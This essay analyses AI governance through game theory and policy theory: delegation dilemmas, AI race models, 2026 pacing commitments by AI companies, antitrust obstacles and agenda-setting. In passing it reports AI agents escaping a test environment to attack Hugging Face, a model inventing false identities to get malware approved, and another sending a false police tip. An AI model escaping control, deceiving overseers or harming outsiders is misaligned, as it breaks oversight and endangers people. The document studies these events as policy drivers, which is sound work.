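Delegating is better by 2 in every row, so each firm does it. All ten end up at 3 − 10 = −7, when they could have had 0 if none had delegated. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even if every director studied the table and agreed that −7 is a terrible result, each firm would still do better by delegating.

Better evidence of the harm wouldn't help much. Suppose a study showed that each act of delegation lowers every firm's payoff by 2 instead of 1. A firm would still gain 3 − 2 = 1 by delegating, so all ten would still delegate, and each would end up at −17.

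A regulator can change it by making the expected penalty, the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it, larger than 2. The fine must be above 8 if inspectors catch one offender in four, and above 40 if they catch one in twenty. Detection matters so much here because delegation is hard to see from outside. An officer who clicks "approve" without reading the file leaves much the same record as one who thought about it. Firms will also look for ways around the rule.

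Firms outside the regulator's jurisdiction cause a different problem. If three of the ten are abroad, they delegate and get 3 − 3 = 0, while the seven that obey the rule get −3 each. Everyone still does better than the −7 they would get without the rule, so it is worth having. But the directors of the seven will probably compare themselves with rivals who are doing better by 3, rather than with the −7 they avoided, and they may lobby to repeal the rule. A rule that covered only two firms would leave both at −8, worse than with no rule. The rule has to cover at least four firms for those that obey it to do better than they would without it. If customers can easily move to a firm abroad, firms lose more by holding back than the table assumes, and the rule has to cover more of them.

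Four firms could also try this without a regulator, by each promising to hold back as long as the other three do. If they all keep the promise, each gets −6 a month. A firm that secretly breaks it gets −4 a month until the others notice, and −7 once they stop holding back too. Compared with keeping the promise, it gains 2 for every month it goes unnoticed and loses 1 for every month afterwards. The promise might hold if the firms can inspect one another quickly, but it is unlikely to if cheating takes years to discover.

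### When restraint pays once others join

In an assurance game, a firm wants to hold back if enough others do the same. Suppose ten banks are each choosing whether to offer human review or delegate. Review costs a bank 4 but brings in 1 for each other bank that also offers it, because customers come to expect it and the banks can share the cost of training. A bank that delegates gets 0. The first bank to offer review loses 4, so none wants to go first. If all ten offer it, each gets 9 − 4 = 5 and would be worse off delegating.

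Conditional promises can be enough in this game. Each bank could sign a statement that it will start human review once five others have signed. Signing is safe because no bank can end up paying the 4 alone. The sixth signature triggers the promise and leaves each of the six with 5 − 4 = 1. The remaining banks would then get 2 by joining. This requires no fines or inspectors, but someone the banks trust has to keep the list.

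The research group therefore needs to know which game the banks are playing. In the delegation game, firms will sign pledges that they have good reason to break. A regulator who hires hundreds of inspectors in an assurance game will waste most of the money. The group could ask the chief executive in private what she would do if every rival restored human review tomorrow. If she would gladly follow, she is describing an assurance game, but if she would see a chance to undercut them, the group needs a regulator. She may not answer honestly, so the group could check her answer against the bank's wage bill and its customers' complaints about delays.

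### Races in which safety costs speed

In models of AI races, unlike in both games, one competitor can be ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster, which would leave everyone with a payoff of 0.

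Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival whose AI turns out safe is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) measures how much a team minds losing. Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *L*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *L*. It would then expect about *s* − *L*, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it stayed behind. The follower does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than *L*/*e*, so the leader must keep *s* at or below *L*/*e* to stay ahead.

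With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* falls to 0.4, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.5 with the same lead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams can make the race more dangerous, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the race can also become more dangerous when teams know more about one another's capabilities.

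The model assumes a single race with one prize. Dafoe has described competitive pressure more generally as a slope, meaning how much a little extra effort improves a competitor's chance of winning. The slope is flat for a competitor who is far ahead or far behind, and steep for rivals who are nearly even. A firm with a comfortable lead may therefore be able to act alone even if its closest rivals could not.

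Companies can also make cooperation more likely. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists ways to do this, such as building trust that others will cooperate and reducing what a company loses if it cooperates and others don't. The smaller that loss, the closer a prisoner's dilemma comes to an assurance game.

### What AI companies did in 2026

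The leading AI companies gave these models an unusually public test in 2026. Most of the evidence concerns how fast the companies develop AI, which is different from a bank handing its lending decisions to AI. But the two overlap, because the companies now delegate part of the work of building each new AI system to the previous one.

In February, Anthropic revised its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The leader in the race model behaves similarly, since a team can only be as safe as its lead allows.

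In July, an open letter called for people to prepare to "pace the frontier", which means slowing the most advanced AI development enough for safety work to keep up. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes the letter as a call to be ready to slow down if necessary. He says much of the argument that followed was about when slowing down would be necessary.

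The question became more urgent that month, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that OpenAI then paused some training and work on its next model. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when every driver has to slow down. He added that no formal agreement required the AI companies to slow down.

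In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a plan divided into steps according to who would have to act (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Anthropic would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. This fits the ten-firm game, where a promise is only as good as the chance of catching a firm that breaks it.

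OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the evaluators, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a voluntary White House accord and didn't mention his pledge.

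OpenAI also published figures on the perplexity of its models, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes that companies will use the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it misses everything a model gains from later training, and that companies process text differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. In the race model, such information increases the danger, so the benefit of publishing it depends on whether common limits follow.

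At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next generation. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, asked for a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

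| Act in 2026 | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revised promise to pause | Conditional | It depends on having a lead |
| July letter | Collective | It asks for joint preparation but binds nobody |
| OpenAI's pause after the July attack | Unilateral | It followed the company's own accident |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Unilateral | Anthropic committed whatever others did |
| OpenAI's evaluators | Conditional | Altman's pledge answered Anthropic's |
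| Limits agreed between companies or states | Collective | No company can adopt them alone |
| OpenAI's perplexity figures | Unilateral | OpenAI published first and hopes for common limits |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Unilateral | Anthropic acted before any law required it |
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Collective | It would bind every leading company |

### Which game are they playing?

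A strict reading of the ten-firm game predicts that no company would do any of this alone, so it is at least partly wrong about AI developers. Amodei explains these unilateral steps as a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, companies can start to lose staff because they lack a safety practice, which makes the situation resemble an assurance game.

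Amodei's evidence that safety practices attract talent is his own experience of recruiting, and candidates have a reason to flatter the company that hires them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates say a safety practice attracted them because Anthropic looks for people who fit its culture, which would give its rivals a false impression of what attracts talent. He also objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards more powerful AI while urging them to be careful. Amodei concedes that there is a tension, because staying ahead gives his company more influence but also speeds up the field.

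Anthropic may have been able to act alone because of its strong commercial position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that it was winning the commercial race in September and preparing to sell shares to the public. That doesn't make its concern insincere, but a company in third place might not be able to do the same. Amodei reportedly says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and if so, the six-week delay was not trivial. The source for his claim is Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his essay and a weak source.

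The acts also differ in how much speed a company gives up. Using outside evaluators gives up relatively little, and OpenAI at least partly followed. Slowing research down gives up much more, and Anthropic chose a 14-day wait for itself while asking for a law that would require one four to six times as long. This is roughly how a company would behave if it were in an assurance game over evaluators and something closer to the ten-firm game over speed. That seems the most likely reading of the year's events, though Anthropic might simply want to test a short wait first.

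Ordinary firms may have less room to act alone than these companies. A bank's customers could reward it for careful lending, but customers don't always pay for safety, even their own. When Ford offered seat belts for $27, only about 2% of buyers took them. Human review is even harder to sell if much of the benefit goes to people other than the customer waiting for an answer.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Dafoe said that technology merely opens a door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Social constructivists would question how hard firms are pressed. They study how particular people made particular choices, and find more dead ends and alternatives than talk of inevitability allows. They worry that "we have no choice" gives companies an excuse. Dafoe replies that reformers also need to know where they will meet resistance, or they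 will waste their effort. The two views are easier to reconcile in a single bank than in history as a whole, because a planner can ask what twenty minutes of review would cost and find out whether the pressure is as strong as the finance director says.

### When an agreement would break competition law

If four banks agreed to keep human review, borrowers might wait longer and pay more. Cartels have the same effect on customers, and competition law exists partly to stop them. The best private solution to the ten-firm game can therefore look much like conduct the law forbids.

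Holland & Knight warns that the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade, could apply to promises between AI companies to slow down, because a court could see the companies as competitors restricting output or innovation. Exemptions for joint research give only partial protection, and both the government and private parties could sue.

Amodei asked the government for what he called a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Federal Trade Commission is one of the two agencies that enforce American competition law. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, says in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that companies asking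 for both regulation and an exemption want barriers against new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse but propose a way to structure talks about safety.

The parties to this dispute are partly talking about different kinds of cooperation. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do that. A 2014 government statement already reassures companies that they can usually share technical information about cyber threats. But, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains, the statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. The law is therefore clearer about sharing warnings, which most companies would gladly do anyway, than about the restraint that none of them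 can risk alone. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether such restraint counted as ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

A company could describe a specific plan to the Justice Department, such as waiting 60 days if its rivals do the same, and ask for the department's view before going ahead. Stanley Woodward, the head of the department's competition division, said that any leading AI company with a concern would get a meeting.

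A law that applied to every company would avoid the difficulty, since companies that obey the same rule don't have to agree with one another. The bank supervisor could likewise require human review without any bank having to coordinate with a competitor. Both the banks and the AI companies therefore have a reason to support rules on themselves, although Ferguson's suspicion is also fair, because large companies can often bear the cost of a rule more easily than new companies can.

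National law still doesn't bind rivals abroad. The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* asks why any state would restrain a technology that promises so much power when its greatest fear is that another state will move faster. Amodei gives this fear as one of his reasons for rejecting a pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Their ban would demand more restraint than Amodei's plan, and it wouldn't bind rivals abroad either.

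### Would loyal AI representatives solve the problem?

Some researchers hope that AI could help people escape these traps. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, has argued that most worries about gradual disempowerment would go away if every person had a capable AI representative that was loyal to them. It would advise people on how to use the power they have, and act for them when asked. David Duvenaud, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit, Douglas and others, doubts that loyalty would be enough. Greenblatt's argument needs four things to be true:

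1. Everyone gets a loyal representative that can compete with those of companies and governments.
2. They get it before they lose their influence.
3. They still have something to bargain with.
4. Loyal representatives can make and keep agreements that people could not.

Greenblatt states the first two as conditions and doesn't claim they will happen by default. Critics think they are unlikely. If a citizen has one modest assistant and her government runs tens of thousands of better ones, the government's systems may talk hers into anything. Duvenaud expects governments to keep the most capable models for themselves, because they won't want citizens to have AI that could organise an effective protest or a coup. One answer is that the powerful are not a single group. If several rival factions had strong models, some might defend public access because it helped them against the others.

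Timing may also be a problem. While AI still needs skilled direction, a company's lawyers will get more from it than a tired worker with ten spare minutes. By the time AI is so good that this difference no longer matters, it may already have taken her job. An AI representative could then advise her on her savings and her vote, but it couldn't make an employer need her. The third condition therefore depends on how much people own and whether governments still have to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues and their critics already disagreed about that before AI representatives entered the debate.

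The fourth condition matters most for the ten firms. If each director asked a perfectly loyal AI adviser how to maximise her firm's payoff, it would tell her to delegate, since that gains her firm 2 whatever the others do. This is good advice for each firm, but when all ten follow it, they end up at −7. Duvenaud illustrates this with several small states in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate peace, but they might also compete to make binding threats first, or refuse a deal because it could weaken their side later. He says he isn't sure which would happen, and that it depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes more intelligent.

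Some experiments are encouraging. In a collective-risk game, players must reach a shared target or risk a loss. According to the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), groups succeeded significantly more often when players chose or programmed an agent to play for them. Delegation also increased cooperation in a series of public goods games, where players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. Delegation might help because players who program an agent have to settle on a strategy before they are tempted to change it. But the review also warns that high inequality may discourage people from using such agents even where they would help most. These games are also much less hostile than an arms race, since players can't try to steal each other's agents.

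AI might help more by changing the conditions actors face than by giving them better private advice. Douglas thinks a great deal of coordination could become possible if people had compelling reasons to trust AI in limited roles, such as neutral arbitrator. An arbitrator could read ten banks' confidential records and report only whether each had kept its promise. If that raised the chance of catching a cheat from one in twenty to one in two, a fine of just over 4 would be enough to deter cheating, where a regulator had needed more than 40. An arbitrator might also let four firms enforce their own agreement. They would still have to agree on who built it, and proving it neutral could be expensive. A firm willing to skip such checks on its own AI would also move faster than one that insisted on them.

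### Problems that an agreement would not fix

Ending the race would not remove every reason to delegate. A state with no rivals could still find machines cheaper and more obedient than soldiers and officials. Douglas's warning that a government may want less human influence therefore applies even without a competitor, as does the argument he made with Kulveit and colleagues about states that no longer need their citizens.

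This is not visible in the ten-firm game because the table includes only the firms' gains and losses. All ten firms would prefer 0 to −7, so an agreement between them helps everyone in the table. Suppose instead that the firms lose nothing and the damage falls on loan officers and on borrowers the software wrongly rejects. Each firm then gains 3 by delegating, and all ten are best off when they all delegate. If they met to discuss AI, they would have no reason to agree on restraint and might well agree to oppose the supervisor's rule.

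A planner therefore has to work out whom delegation harms before trying to bring competitors together. If much of the harm falls on the banks, they may welcome a supervisor who makes all of them slow down. If it falls on people outside the banks, those people need a way to penalize delegation, such as a right to compensation or a vote that the government still needs.

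## How policy theories identify who could act, and when

A legislature has to create a right to compensation for borrowers whom software wrongly rejects, but legislators ignore most of the proposals they receive. Political scientists have long studied why legislators suddenly take up a few. Three of their theories each give a planner something different to look for before she approaches anyone.

### Kingdon's open window

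In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon described three "streams" that mostly run separately. In one, people try to persuade officials that some condition is a problem. In another, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone in power wants them. The third is politics, meaning elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. A proposal has its best chance of being adopted when it is ready at the same time as a recognised problem and political will, which Kingdon called an open window. Because windows soon close, much depends on policy entrepreneurs, people who spend years on a favourite proposal and attach it to whatever problem is worrying officials at the time.

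Kingdon built the theory from 247 interviews with people in and around the US government between 1976 and 1979, and from 23 case studies in health and transport. Entrepreneurs mattered in 15 of the cases and were unimportant in three. He found that officials notice problems through indicators such as road deaths, through feedback on existing programmes, and through "focusing events" such as a plane crash.

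Suppose the research group that wants US supervisors to count overrides also wants a law for lenders outside the supervisors' authority. On Kingdon's theory, it should draft the bill now, find a legislator glad to sponsor it, and wait for a problem the bill would help solve. The theory gives no estimate of how long that will take. Kingdon thought chance played a large part, and an open window is easy to identify once a law has passed. In 2016 Michael Jones and colleagues reviewed 311 applications of the theory and found that researchers often used its concepts inconsistently, which makes their results hard to combine.

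### Sabatier's coalitions

Paul Sabatier, who had compared top-down and bottom-up planning in 1986, later developed a theory of advocacy coalitions, which are lasting alliances of legislators, officials, lobbyists, researchers and journalists held together by shared beliefs. The deepest beliefs concern basic values, such as how much freedom matters compared with equality. Above these are beliefs about a whole policy area, such as whether governments should tell lenders how to work. The shallowest concern details, such as how often a bank should report. Evidence can change people's minds about details, but it rarely changes their deeper beliefs. Sabatier therefore thought that researchers should follow a policy for a decade or more, and that major change usually needs either an outside shock, such as a change of government, or a stalemate that hurts both sides.

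Some of the early evidence came from fights over building around Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada. Sabatier and his colleagues surveyed the participants and found that people saw their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they were. A later review counted 161 applications of the theory between 2007 and 2014, many of them on energy and the environment. Like Kingdon's theory, this one is much better at explaining than predicting. Most shocks don't lead to major change, and the theory can't be used to predict which ones will.

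The theory does help the group choose what to ask for. A bankers' association that objects to governments setting staffing levels probably won't change its mind because of an override figure, but it might accept one more line on a form it already fills in. The group should also look for what Sabatier called a policy broker, someone both sides trust who cares more about settling the dispute than about who wins.

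### Baumgartner and Jones's long calm

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), asked why a policy can stay almost the same for decades and then change within a few years. They called this pattern "punctuated equilibrium", a term from evolutionary biology. During the stable period, a few specialists control the policy, and the public approves of it or pays it no attention. This period ends when attention turns to the policy's faults, or when opponents find another venue, such as a court, a state government or a rival committee of Congress.

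Their best-known example is American nuclear power. In the 1950s one federal agency and one joint committee of Congress ran it, and the press was mostly enthusiastic. Opponents took their case to licensing hearings, courts and state governments, and press coverage turned against the industry. Orders for new reactors had nearly stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so the accident came too late to have caused the change.

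Baumgartner and Jones later found the same pattern in US government budgets. Most yearly changes in spending are tiny, but very large changes are far more common than they would be if changes followed a bell curve. This is strong evidence that policy moves in jumps, but it is little help in forecasting when the next jump will come.

A researcher who follows this theory asks who controls the issue now and who else could claim it. For loans, the bank supervisor controls it, but a state attorney general or a civil rights agency might claim part of it if the lending software rejected one group of applicants more often than another.

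### The order of events in 2026

American AI policy changed quickly in 2026, but the dates only partly support attributing this to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, or to the year's AI security incidents more broadly. Dempsey made the broader claim in October, writing in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* that the year's incidents had "generated a policy and regulatory whirlwind".

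| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 February | The White House opposes an AI safety bill in Utah, which then dies |
| May | The Illinois legislature passes SB 315, which requires yearly safety audits of the largest AI developers |
| 4 June | A draft federal bill by two members of the House becomes public |
| 6 July | The governor of Illinois signs SB 315 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack but doesn't know who was behind it |
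| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible |
| 23 July | The same two House members introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| 9 September | California's governor signs SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent AI auditors |
| 18 September | He orders state agencies to carry out both laws sooner |
| 29 September | Technology leaders sign a voluntary accord at the White House |
| 18 November | California's expert panel recommends mandatory testing and emergency shutdown powers |

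The attack can't explain the Illinois law, because the governor signed it ten days before Hugging Face announced the attack. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that the state Senate had approved it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. Kingdon's theory explains the law better. A proposal was ready because California and New York had passed similar laws in 2025, two legislators pushed it, and the governor could present it as a response to Congress's failure to act. Earlier incidents also played some part. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that one sponsor, Daniel Didech, cited a mass shooting he called AI-inspired, an attack on a water utility, and a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release to the public.

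The Utah bill shows how much the political stream mattered. It set the same computing power and revenue thresholds as the Illinois bill for the companies with the heaviest duties, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. Then the White House told the Republican leader of the state Senate in a letter that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A letter from a Republican administration presumably has more influence in Utah than in Illinois. The two bills also differed in content, so the comparison is imperfect. But a campaigner with one model bill and enough money for one state would have done better in Illinois.

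California is a mixed case. Legislators had introduced both auditor bills in early 2025, and the sponsor of SB 813 said it enacted a recommendation by an earlier panel of experts. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bills, he mentioned concern about recent incidents, according to La Nación's *las leyes en California que regulan el uso de la IA*. The attack may have made the bills easier to sign, but it wasn't the reason they were written. They are also milder than the mood in September might suggest, since neither requires AI companies to be audited, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

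The attack probably had more effect on Newsom's order nine days later. The order brought some of the new laws' deadlines forward by about a year and set up the panel that reported in November. It also revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years before (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The narrower law he signed after that veto didn't cover the July attack (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the vetoed bill, is close to Kingdon's idea of a policy entrepreneur. In November voters elected him to Congress, where he wants to bring in independently verified safety standards.

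US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. They had already circulated a draft in June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), so the attack could have affected their timing but not their decision to write a bill. Congress still hadn't passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

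The main fight in Congress was over whether a federal law should override stricter state ones, and Sabatier's theory fits it well. The trade group CCIA wanted one national standard in March and still wanted one in late November. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC had opposed every federal attempt to override state laws since the previous December. The attack came in the middle of this dispute, and neither side changed its basic position. But a year is a short test of a theory about decades, and the industry was divided. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, while TechNet, another industry group, objected to its audits.

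Baumgartner and Jones would look at the venues where policy is made. State legislatures were writing binding rules, while the accord that technology leaders signed with President Trump left companies to "self-police", in his words. An industry facing strict state rules has reason to prefer dealing with a president who lets it police itself. The accord came after two months of alarming news, but the timing doesn't show whether the alarm led to it or the companies hoped it would head off stricter rules.

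The November elections then gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to keep the subject for their own committees. Anyone planning to brief Congress in January needs to know whether the panel will be created, since a banking committee and an AI panel would probably treat a bill about loan officers very differently.

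### Why slow erosion gets less attention

The political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event more strictly than Kingdon had. Under his definition, the event is sudden, fairly rare and harmful or potentially harmful, and officials and the public learn of it at about the same time. An agent hacking a website meets this definition, but a loan officer checking a little less each month doesn't, even if thousands of others do the same.

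News coverage in 2026 followed this pattern. The October entries in the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) concern an Anthropic model that invented false identities to get malware approved, and another that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. A list of incidents can't include the erosion of human judgement, because that has no date, so its absence doesn't prove that editors are biased against slow change.

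Lawmakers' remedies had the same slant. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the California panel's recommendations include letting officials order an emergency shutdown and cutting companies' deadline for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours. More than two dozen House members joined a new AI caucus that plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction or someone compromises them. These are sensible responses to the hacks, but a bank whose software works perfectly would not trigger them.

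Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the law closest to the lending example, fared worse. It covered important decisions about credit, jobs and housing, and National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* distinguishes it from laws aimed at the most powerful models. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The Hugging Face attack came two months later, so it didn't distract anyone from defending the original law. But if there had been a recent scandal over automated lending, the law might have been harder to weaken.

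Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that policy myopia, the tendency to put visible crises ahead of invisible structural risks, is the main way people would lose control of government to very capable AI. In this account, the AI systems that carry the news amplify whatever causes the most outrage. Institutions move their money and best staff to the latest crisis and lose the ability to think ahead. They then hand more decisions to AI because their own people can no longer make them. The staffing problem could also arise on a small scale, for example if a supervisor's best examiners spent the autumn on hacked websites and nobody was left to study loan officers.

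Sahoo's argument is conceptual, and its numbers add little. In the model, an institution that delegates every decision and never uses its own judgement loses 8% of its capacity each year from delegating and another 9% from disuse. The equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can fall or stay level but never rise. Sahoo reports that a point of no return appears under every set of assumptions tested, after 8 to 50 years, but an equation that allows no recovery was likely to give that result.

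Sahoo puts spending on prevention at $150 billion in 2007 and calls this about 86% of the federal total, but the US government spent roughly $2.7 trillion that year, so the share would be closer to 5%. The paper also doesn't address Baumgartner and Jones, whose work suggests the objection that attention moves on and neglected problems sometimes come back with great force.

Some slow harms got a political response in 2026. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, without an event like the Hugging Face attack to prompt them. California also restricted dismissals by software, in a law sponsored by a union federation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. So slowness alone doesn't keep a problem off the agenda. People can see a data centre being built nearby, and a dismissed worker knows what she has lost and may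 have a union, but a borrower may never learn that no person read her application. Slow harms like hers are the hardest to get onto the agenda, because they give nobody an obvious reason to complain.

Campaigners can sometimes get action on a slow problem by attaching it to a sudden one. Along with the shutdown powers, California's panel recommended making developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. That figure would roughly measure how far the companies are delegating their own research to AI, and the panel included it because of a series of hacks. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment could therefore do more by defending this recommendation than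 by starting a separate campaign. But officials may design the disclosure to prevent accidents, in which case it would show how much computing AI does but not who chooses the research.

### What could take the place of a disaster

The publication of an indicator can draw attention as an event does if it happens on a fixed date and the result embarrasses somebody. In December 2001 the OECD released its first PISA results, which compare the abilities of 15-year-olds across countries. German pupils scored below average, although Germans had thought well of their schools. The public was shocked, and the German states agreed on national standards within a few years. American pupils scored close to the average, which drew little attention. The results seem to have mattered most where they contradicted what people believed.

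A bank supervisor could try something similar by publishing, on the same day every year, the share of planted errors that officers at each large bank had caught. A famous bank at the bottom of the table might draw attention, while a national average would probably go unnoticed. The banks would fight to keep their names out for the same reason, so the supervisor might have to settle for showing each bank its own rank.

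Court cases work differently, because they tie a slow harm to a particular person. In October New York banned chatbot features that build emotional dependency in children. Scary Mommy's *New York’s New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* links the law to Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, and whose parents sued OpenAI in 2025. Such dependency grows over months, but the lawsuit gave reporters and legislators a specific case to discuss.

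Courts also offer a venue that the specialists don't control. In 1971, a federal court forced the agency in charge of nuclear power to take environmental harm seriously when it licensed reactors. But a plaintiff needs a specific injury. A wrongly rejected borrower could qualify if she found out what had happened, while a citizen whose government needs her slightly less than it did ten years ago almost certainly couldn't. Government lawsuits also tend to be about whatever is in the news. California's attorney general, for example, sued OpenAI in November over the cyberattacks.

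Scheduled reviews open a policy window even when nothing has gone wrong. Kingdon noticed that some windows open predictably, such as when a budget is due or a law comes up for renewal. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 applies this to a slow problem by requiring an independent committee to report to Parliament on progress every year and the government to reply. Ministers can reply without taking any action, but they have to address the subject.

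Choosing the interval is difficult. The draft federal law would have overridden state AI rules for three years, at least giving Congress a date to return to the question. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". A short interval with a small task may work better. Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028, and a researcher could ask the state to add a question about which decisions inside an AI company still need a person's approval.

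Sahoo proposes giving institutions that work on prevention a budget that can't be diverted to crises and that only a large majority can change. This would protect the examiners who study loan officers. It would also keep paying them if their work turned out to be useless, a waste Sahoo accepts as a tradeoff.

The last substitute is a community of experts who agree before politicians are interested. The political scientist Peter Haas called such groups epistemic communities in 1992. In his definition, the members have recognised expertise and share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. One of his cases was the ozone layer, which was thinning slowly and invisibly. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain gases in fridges and spray cans would damage it, and governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Haas gave much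 of the credit to a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials.

But the ozone case also involved a dramatic event. In 1985, British scientists reported a huge seasonal hole over Antarctica. Haas expected politicians to turn to such experts especially after a shock. Birkland compared disasters and found that earthquakes led Congress to discuss prevention more than hurricanes did. He thought this was partly because earthquakes had an organised community of scientists and engineers ready to explain what to do. Experts may therefore be better at shaping the response to an event than at prompting action without one.

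In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) call for a community of this kind. They want their fellow AI researchers to work with arms-control specialists, and count gradual disempowerment among the risks the two groups could address. Their paper is an appeal, so it doesn't show that such a community would succeed. The community would also need a way to verify what an AI system will do. When a 1987 treaty banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked the same from outside, experts built a detector that told them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable method for AI systems.

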